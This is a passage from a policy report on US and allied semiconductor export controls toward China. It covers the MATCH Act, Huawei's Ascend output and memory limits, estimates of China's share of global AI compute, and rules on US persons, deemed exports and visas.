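TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. CSIS later put the number of dies at more than 2 million, based on conversations with government officials. The case probably matters more than any known smuggling case, even though Sophgo got the dies by ordering them from TSMC.

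BIS responded with the foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that it binds two kinds of company, those that print circuits on wafers and those that package and test the finished chips. Both must presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

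- The designer is one that BIS has approved, or comes from a friendly country and meets reporting conditions.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count.

The transistor count is a sensible thing to check because a packager can estimate it from the die's area and manufacturing process, whereas a customer can lie about what a chip is for. An H100 has 80 billion transistors.

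BIS had to decide which designers could rely on the second and third routes. A Chinese company can set up a chip design firm in Singapore or Malaysia and order chips through it. In early 2025 TSMC reportedly dropped a small Singaporean customer, PowerAir, on suspicion of links to Huawei.

In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of routes open to designers in places where advanced AI chips require a licence, which now include both countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the change also applies to designers whose ultimate parent is in such a place. Designers that follow the rules also lose the quick route, and South Korea's Electronic Times reported concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms would lose business.

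### What the equipment rules miss

Stockpiling has been the largest gap in the controls. The Dutch announced their plans in March 2023, six months before licensing began, and ASML could deliver machines under existing licences until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 46% in the third quarter of 2023. The buying continued, and IO+ puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. It says more than 300 of these machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories.

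Many of those sales were legal because the buyer said it would make older chips. An immersion machine suited to 28 nm chips can also make 7 nm ones with repeated exposures, so the rules' effectiveness depends on what the factory does after delivery. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that SMIC had linked two buildings in Shanghai with a bridge for carrying wafers, although US restrictions applied to only one of them.

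Components are a smaller problem for now but could become a larger one. Chinese toolmakers still buy foreign valves, pumps, lasers and optics. If a government blocks exports of an etching machine but allows exports of the parts, it helps Chinese companies build a replacement.

Servicing is the gap in the controls that matters most to factories already running. ChinaTalk describes engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron who work full time inside Chinese factories, calibrating machines and replacing parts. The US has barred American toolmakers from working in advanced Chinese factories since 2022, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service machines there, including models whose sale they would now block.

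### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, Republican Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House, and Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim introduced it in the Senate. As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) contains two bans.

One applies to the whole of China and covers equipment that no Chinese company makes in volume at a comparable standard. It names some machines, including every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay", which would end the arguments over the 1.5 and 2.4 nm overlay thresholds. It also names tools for cryogenic etching (used to make flash storage) and for making the vertical connections in stacked memory.

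The other ban would bar all equipment, components and servicing for "covered facilities". These include every advanced Chinese-owned factory and any facility that belongs to Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt from both bans.

Allied countries would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that the Commerce Department would have to:

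1. Certify to Congress that all the supplier countries have done so, or list those that haven't.
2. Extend American jurisdiction to equipment, parts and servicing from the countries on the list, even where the American content is tiny.
The department could lift those controls from a country that later adopted its own, but it would have to restore them if the country backslid.

Officials could delay the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking concrete steps. They would also have to show what they had done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime, which is a risk given what happened in 2023.

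The ban on covered facilities avoids the problem of distinguishing older processes from advanced ones by applying to both. SMIC's 28 nm lines would lose foreign equipment and support along with its 7 nm lines. This is much broader than BIS's approach in 2024, which made an exception for less advanced factories. For the listed companies, the bill as introduced would effectively mean decoupling.

The bill would also remove discretion from the executive branch. Officials now assess each subsidiary of a listed company separately and may approve licences, whereas the bill would cover new subsidiaries automatically, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The House text would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates the case when it calls the resulting controls almost immutable.

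### The case for the bill

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". That is not literally true, because China makes large numbers of chips on machines it already has. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues more carefully that the bill would close the gap between American and allied controls, and calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China’s AI supply chain". The yield example supports that view, since a factory without EUV needs more immersion machines to produce the same output.

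Supporters also appeal to fairness. American toolmakers gave up service contracts in China in 2022, assuming allied companies would soon have to do the same, but the allied companies kept the revenue. ChinaTalk says servicing in China can bring in up to 25% of a company's income.

People disagree most about what a ban on servicing chipmaking machines in China would do. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would all be inoperable within a year. But the engineers who maintain them are mostly Chinese and live in China, often working for subcontractors, and Chinese factories could hire them at higher pay.

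Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, usually from Gigaphoton of Japan or ASML's subsidiary Cymer. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. ChinaTalk concedes that nobody knows how this would turn out. Chinese factories kept running after American engineers left in 2022, but Dutch and Japanese engineers were still there.

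A ban on servicing chipmaking equipment would probably reduce Chinese factories' output and yield within a year or two without shutting them down. It would hurt most in lithography, where China has the fewest alternatives.

### Objections from the Netherlands, the EU and ASML

The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding what ASML can sell. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given the existing agreements, and said Europe must be able to determine its own economic future. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

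That last quotation comes from *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet that has an interest in publicising disputes between allies. But the Dutch make the same objection as Šefčovič.

Dutch and Japanese resistance has a precedent. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is weak because Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and because they have already accepted some American jurisdiction over chip equipment. Both points are fair, but the rule they accepted exempts them, and they may not accept one that doesn't.

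The Dutch have a better argument, which is that the United States is asking ASML to give up Chinese customers while licensing Nvidia to sell H200s to China and taking a 25% cut. American officials could answer that selling chips while withholding the means to make them keeps China dependent, but that would persuade few people in The Hague. Even CNAS, which supports the bill, calls the request "a hard ask" and wants Washington to tighten its own chip controls too.

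ASML has been sceptical of the security argument for some time. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that American pressure to restrict its sales was looking more economically motivated. The company has a lot to lose:

- Chinese customers account for about a fifth of its revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A fifth of its 2025 sales of €32.7 billion would be about €6.5 billion.
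- The research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of sales in China.
- IO+ gives a higher figure of up to $9 billion, of which servicing is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

Morningstar added that demand is so strong that ASML could redirect most of those sales elsewhere, which would make its immediate loss much smaller than the headline figures. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose sales.

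ASML could also face penalties from both China and the United States. Chinese regulations issued in April 2026 allow Beijing to retaliate against foreign laws that reach into China, and IO+ reports heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. A company could therefore be breaking Chinese law if it stopped servicing SMIC's machines, or American law if it continued.

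The longer-term worry is that the controls will create competitors. CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10–15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and attributes much of the growth to the controls. Engineers in Shenzhen, including former ASML employees, have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine partly from second-hand ASML parts. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the machine could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

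The controls surely pushed Chinese factories to buy from local suppliers they had avoided for years. But in 2015 Beijing set out to replace foreign equipment, and it has spent an estimated $150 billion on its chip industry, so part of the rise would have come anyway. CNAS adds that Chinese engineers learn from imported machines and the people who service them, so continued sales also help China build its own. The bill's success depends most on how quickly China could replace an immersion machine, which this evidence does not establish.

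### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill, and by July supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's defence bill (Office of Sen. Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three chip bills. At the end of November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the United States should not set export policy for Dutch companies. His government was working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and planned to ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*, 2026).

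*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that House Republicans released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages on 8 December that included the MATCH Act. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the Act was too broad and might slip to 2027, which might have given the Dutch more time. Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, said the Act's text was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

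Sjoerdsma left for Washington the next day to lobby against it. The House could vote that week, but the Senate would also have to pass the defence bill, and President Trump would have to sign it.

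## How many AI chips China can make, and how much compute it has

Controls on equipment and memory affect Chinese AI through the number of good chips Chinese companies can make. Huawei designs most of those chips and sells them as Ascend. It increasingly relies on SMIC to make the processors, and its main Chinese source of memory is CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker.

### Huawei's output in 2026

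Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 the year before. Nvidia will produce about four times as many chips, and each of them is much faster. The two advantages multiply:

| | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's lead | 3.9 times | 6.6 times | 26 times |

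Huawei's output is therefore 3.8% of Nvidia's, and would be at most 6% using the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, as well as those of smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of the H100, which went on sale in 2022, and the H200, which BIS now licenses for China. Its TPP is even lower than that of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, which has 0.76 times the TPP of an H100. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks it did so to improve yield. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but SMIC will have to make most of the 950's.

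Larger dies have much lower yields. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. If faults are equally common per square millimetre on larger dies, 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies would work and 18% of the 665-square-millimetre ones.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of Huawei's 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more than arithmetic for running models.

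### Why memory is the tightest limit

In Epoch AI's model, Huawei runs out of fast memory before it runs out of processors. The 1.5 million chips get their memory from four sources:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
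| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Huawei's designs also suggest that HBM is scarce. The 950PR, which makes up half of the total, has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Huawei intends it for reading prompts, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and saves HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has used most of its stockpile of foreign HBM. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks, or 208 million gigabytes in all. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this and had used about 122 million gigabytes by the end of 2025, including waste. The rest of Huawei's share is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000 in the table, a figure Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

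CXMT is expanding quickly to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis expects it to raise the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. It splits the gap into two parts:

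Nvidia's lead in compute = lead in usable HBM × lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM

| Year | Lead in usable HBM | Lead in compute per gigabyte | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

CXMT's expansion removes most of the memory shortage. But Nvidia's chips improve much faster than Huawei's over the same two years, so the total gap only halves. After that, slow processors limit Huawei more than scarce memory does.

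The 1% figure is for what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Huawei's actual output will probably be higher, because most of its 2026 chips use slower or foreign memory, and it could keep using both. In Epoch AI's very optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers produce eighteen times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

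### SMIC's processes and China's EUV effort

SMIC's best process in mass production, which it calls N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its 2026 chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20%, but TSMC is improving too, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay roughly twice SMIC's through 2030. To increase density further with its DUV machines, SMIC would have to add exposures, which would reduce output and yield. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) cited reports that SMIC's yields were below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

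A Chinese EUV machine would change this. The Shenzhen prototype generates EUV light, but a working machine must also steer that light with almost perfectly smooth mirrors, because lenses absorb it, and position the wafer to within about a nanometre. Reuters reported that the government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production in 2019.

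Chinese engineers should need less time than that, because they know that the method works and can draw on former ASML staff and old ASML parts. Epoch AI still thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to be ready until after 2030. That seems a reasonable guess, though outsiders know very little about the project.

Huawei plans to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking one processor die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and reports that partial stacking raised the density of its 2026 model by 54%. Its first stacked Ascend AI chip is due in 2030. AI chips are much harder to stack because they produce far more heat and are larger, which makes it less likely that both layers will work. At the fault rate in the yield example above, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1% or 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre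 dies would.

The US controls do little to stop China from stacking chips. The export rules don't cover most of the machines that align and bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own processors in 2028, using a much denser process.

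### Linking many weaker chips

For now, Huawei makes up for its slower chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend is a third as fast as a Blackwell, but Huawei's system has five times as many chips and is almost twice as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, according to SemiAnalysis.

Huawei planned to follow these with far larger systems, one with 8,192 chips at the end of 2026 and another with 15,488 a year later. In Nvidia's system and in CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei can't build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it groups the 8,192 chips into racks of 64, joins 16 racks into a pod and connects eight pods. Neighbouring chips can exchange data quickly, but messages between distant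 ones share links that may become congested.

How well this works depends on whether Huawei's CANN software, which is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, can keep most of the traffic local. Huawei hasn't published how much data can cross the whole system at once. Perhaps the best sign that large Chinese clusters can work is the food-delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

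Linking chips lets a developer use more of them on one problem, but it doesn't add to the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei can make in a year. If a company puts 8,192 chips into one system, those chips aren't available to its other customers.

### Forecasts that differ from Epoch AI's

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The Council must have started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's production.

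At the other extreme, a Huawei executive quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions on compute. But in September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The shortage casts doubt on the executive's claim and also supports the opponents of H200 sales.

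The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, which sounds much less optimistic, because Huawei can win half of a market from which Nvidia is largely absent and still produce a small fraction of what Nvidia sells elsewhere.

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascend AI chips for that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made twice as many. Foreign parts explain much of the difference, and Huawei can't count on getting them again. However, Huawei presented a faster version of its roadmap in September 2026, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*.

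Shilov reports that the 15,488-chip system can perform 120 million trillion operations per second. If these are 4-bit operations, each chip would be almost four times as fast as the 950, whereas Epoch AI assumed that the next generation would be twice as fast. Doubling Huawei's 2028 output would raise it from about 1% to about 2% of Nvidia's.

### China's share of the world's compute

Besides each year's production, Chinese developers can use chips from earlier years, smuggled chips and rented ones. Published estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things.

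Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips, measured by compute, at the end of 2025. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers had bought, but not smuggled chips or compute rented abroad.

A second method tracks chips across borders. Using customs records and domestic production data, Epoch AI found that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. This method should capture any smuggled chips that were declared on arrival in China. It counts chips by location, so a server in Malaysia that ByteDance rents doesn't count as Chinese.

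The 15% figure is older and comes from a list of large AI clusters that Epoch AI compiled from public sources up to 2025. The list covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, warned that the Chinese numbers were lower bounds. But the list also missed many American clusters, so China's true share could have been higher or lower than 15%.

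ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* went through the possible sources one by one and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its figures help to reconcile the others. The last column adds up the sources and divides by a world total of 20 million:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Running share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 2.3% |
| Huawei | 700,000 | 5.8% |
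| Other Chinese chipmakers | 200,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 9.1% |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 14.2% |

The first two rows cover the same compute as the ownership estimate and nearly match it. Including all compute physically in China brings the share close to the customs figure. Adding rented compute brings it to 14%, which is close to the old 15% only by coincidence, since the cluster list didn't count rentals.

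China had 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a speech on the website of its National Data Administration. (A PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is consistent with the table's range of 1.4 to 1.8 million before rentals.

The last two rows are much less certain than the others. ChinaTalk's full range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher median for smuggling, 660,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server, that would be over 1.1 million H100s, though the estimate includes chips that arrived in 2026.

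The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented compute for large training runs, though ChinaTalk thinks it probably would. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the developer only needs to send the training data in and download the finished model. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

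### Horinger and Colossus 2

National totals don't show how much compute a developer can use in one place, which matters for training the largest models. One of China's biggest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Colossus 2 alone has roughly as much compute as all the chips that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

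Cottier and Bye worked mainly from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each roof and estimated how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much power the servers inside can draw. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that three of the buildings were running. They inferred from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

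Each step adds uncertainty, and their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. They also searched China's other data-centre hubs and found just two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger has about as much compute as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, so it will probably fall further behind the largest sites.

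The site also shows how much more power weaker chips need for the same compute. It has 170 megawatts of power for its servers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwells draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how its vast expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap in AI. More electricity makes it easier to use inefficient chips, but it doesn't make up for the chips Huawei can't produce.

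### How much of the gap the controls explain

The controls clearly explain much of Huawei's weakness. Without them, Huawei could order processors from TSMC and HBM from South Korea, as it did, directly or indirectly, for many of the chips it sold up to 2025. The controls explain less of SMIC's weakness. SMIC was well behind TSMC before the United States restricted the equipment it could buy, and Intel also fell behind TSMC although it could buy any machine it wanted.

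The amount of compute Chinese companies would own if they could buy freely is harder to estimate. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other restricted destinations had recently provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a 20% share of the world's compute, it would have owned about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice the amount the table shows in the country. This is probably too high, because Chinese buyers were stockpiling in 2023 and American spending has since grown greatly. By this rough estimate, the controls may have cut the compute in China by up to half, but China would have been far behind the United States even without them.

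Spending explains much of the rest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies have less AI income to pay for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The controls may contribute to this income gap, since a company short of compute can serve fewer customers, but American firms also have richer customers at home.

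Demand for AI chips in China is strong in 2026, judging by the high prices of Nvidia servers there and Huawei's decision to put off foreign sales. Beijing's own policy now has a large effect on how much compute China has. If most of the nearly 900,000 chips that BIS licensed for China in 2026 were H200s, they would provide about as much compute as Huawei's output for the year. But Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November.

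Chinese companies would own about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, counting the earlier stock and Huawei's production that year. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would increase that by nearly a third. But Nvidia's 2026 production exceeds the world's stock at the end of 2025, so even with those chips, China's legally owned share of the world's stock would be only about 6%.

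## Rules on people: work, visas and access to technology

Former ASML engineers helped build the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, so China can gain know-how even when it can't import the machine. The United States has no single policy on people as it does on chips. BIS controls what Americans may do for Chinese chip factories and what technology foreigners may see inside the United States. Immigration officials decide who may come to study or work, and prosecutors pursue theft and fraud. These agencies wrote their rules for different reasons, and some of the rules conflict.

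### Americans who help Chinese chip factories

Most export controls apply to items that US law covers, but an American engineer in Wuhan who repairs a Japanese machine with Japanese parts might not export anything. In October 2022 BIS closed this gap by extending the controls to this kind of work by Americans.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had power over "US persons" who help foreign countries with nuclear weapons, missiles or military intelligence, but it generally applied only if they knew what their work was for. BIS argued that China's merging of civilian and military industry made this hard to know, so it required US persons to get a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories, even if they did not know where the chips would go. Rhodium Group had predicted a few weeks earlier that BIS might use this power, and warned that it would reach far because Americans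 work all along the supply chain.

*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the government's online text of its regulations (eCFR), sets out the rule as of August 2026. A US person needs a licence to authorise the shipment of equipment or materials to an advanced Chinese-owned factory, to deliver them or to service them there, even if the items themselves are outside American jurisdiction. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. Clerical work is exempt, as is any activity not directly related to supplying or servicing a specific item.

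An American manager at SMIC who approves the purchase of a Japanese etching machine breaks the rule, but an American accountant who keeps the company's books doesn't. Press reports often described the rule too broadly, as a ban on Americans working in China's chip industry.

Within days of the rule, KLA and Lam Research pulled staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the details. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some of them had to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the toolmaker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, was an American citizen in 2022, but AMEC's annual report for 2024 lists him as a Chinese national.

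A year later BIS exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in a list of friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The rule no longer stops an American on ASML's staff from servicing a Dutch machine in Shanghai. It still applies to American companies and to Americans who work for Chinese ones.

Wilful violations of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison. But the cases that the Bureau of Industry and Security calls landmarks in its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 concern equipment, software and servers. The rule on US persons had most of its effect in its first weeks, when companies withdrew staff without any prosecutions.

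### Deemed exports: a Chinese engineer in California

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024).

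Suppose a Chinese citizen joins a chip design company in California on a work visa. If a colleague gives her controlled design files, this counts as an export to China under US deemed-export rules, even if the files never leave California. If she had already become a Canadian citizen, it would count as an export to Canada. The rules stop applying to her once she has a green card, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

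The same engineer counts as a US person under the rule on Chinese factories, because BIS's definition, which the National Law Review reproduces, includes "any person in the United States". The two sets of rules therefore classify people differently:

| Person | Bound by the US-persons rule? | Does giving them controlled technology count as a deemed export? |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen in Shanghai | Yes | No, but sending it to China is an ordinary export |
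| Chinese citizen with a green card, in California | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, in California | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | No | No, but sending it to China is an ordinary export |

The October 2022 rule does not require US employers to get a licence before Chinese employees can work on AI chips, because BIS excluded deemed exports (releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States) from the new requirement. BIS decided this after consulting the National Security Council and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Officials reasoned that the security benefits of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would pass technology home, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024).

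Requirements under other rules still apply despite that exclusion. In September 2024 BIS added controls on technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest type. According to a flowchart by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024), companies need a licence to share this technology with Chinese nationals hired after 6 September 2024, but a general authorisation covers those they already employed. The engineer from Nanjing could therefore design an AI chip without a licence but need one to work on gate-all-around transistors for its successor.

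The inspector general accepted the 2022 decision but objected to how little BIS did about the risk. BIS relies partly on companies to track which foreign employees can see which files, and has no programme for assessing how well they do it. When BIS asked for public comments, most supported the exclusion on the grounds that a licence requirement would hamper recruitment and force out experienced staff. BIS eventually agreed to take more precautions and said it was planning more outreach to companies. The audit didn't identify any leak caused by the exclusion, but this is only mildly reassuring given the lack of checks.

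This exclusion is perhaps the clearest case of derisking among the American controls. Officials could have applied the controls to thousands of Chinese engineers, but chose not to after considering how that would harm the United States.

### Visas for students and workers

US immigration law applies earlier, by keeping some people out of the country. President Trump issued Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ever studied at, worked for or received funding from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Undergraduates are exempt. Consular officers apply the rule when they interview applicants. The State Department can also revoke visas it has already issued, and had revoked more than 1,000 by September 2020.

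The government has never published the list of organisations. Applicants generally assume it includes the seven universities with the closest ties to China's defence industry, such as Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. Officials would probably refuse a visa to a Beihang graduate with a place on an American AI doctorate, whatever she had studied at Beihang, but might grant one to a Tsinghua graduate with the same interests. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. President Biden kept the proclamation, which has no expiry date.

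On 28 May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields". He didn't define either group. The party has about 100 million members, so a loose reading of "connections" could cover almost any applicant. Two weeks later Trump said Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade deal, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, more than twice the number then enrolled. None of these statements changed Proclamation 10043, which remained the narrower and more durable restriction.

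Graduates who want to stay usually need an H-1B, an employer-sponsored visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions. He justified it mainly as protection for American workers, and it applies to every nationality. Indians receive about 70% of H-1B approvals and Chinese citizens about 12%.

The $100,000 H-1B payment affects Chinese AI researchers less than its size suggests. Immigration officials clarified in October 2025 that it doesn't apply to people already in the country who change from a student visa to an H-1B, which is how most Chinese graduates of American universities get one. Employers pay it when they recruit directly from abroad. A leading AI company can easily afford it, but a university hiring a postdoc often can't. A federal judge upheld the payment in December 2025. Trump's proclamation set the payment to expire after 12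 months, on 21 September 2026, unless he extended it.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. The department told prosecutors across the country to look for such cases under existing laws, and named university researchers among the people China might use to collect technology.

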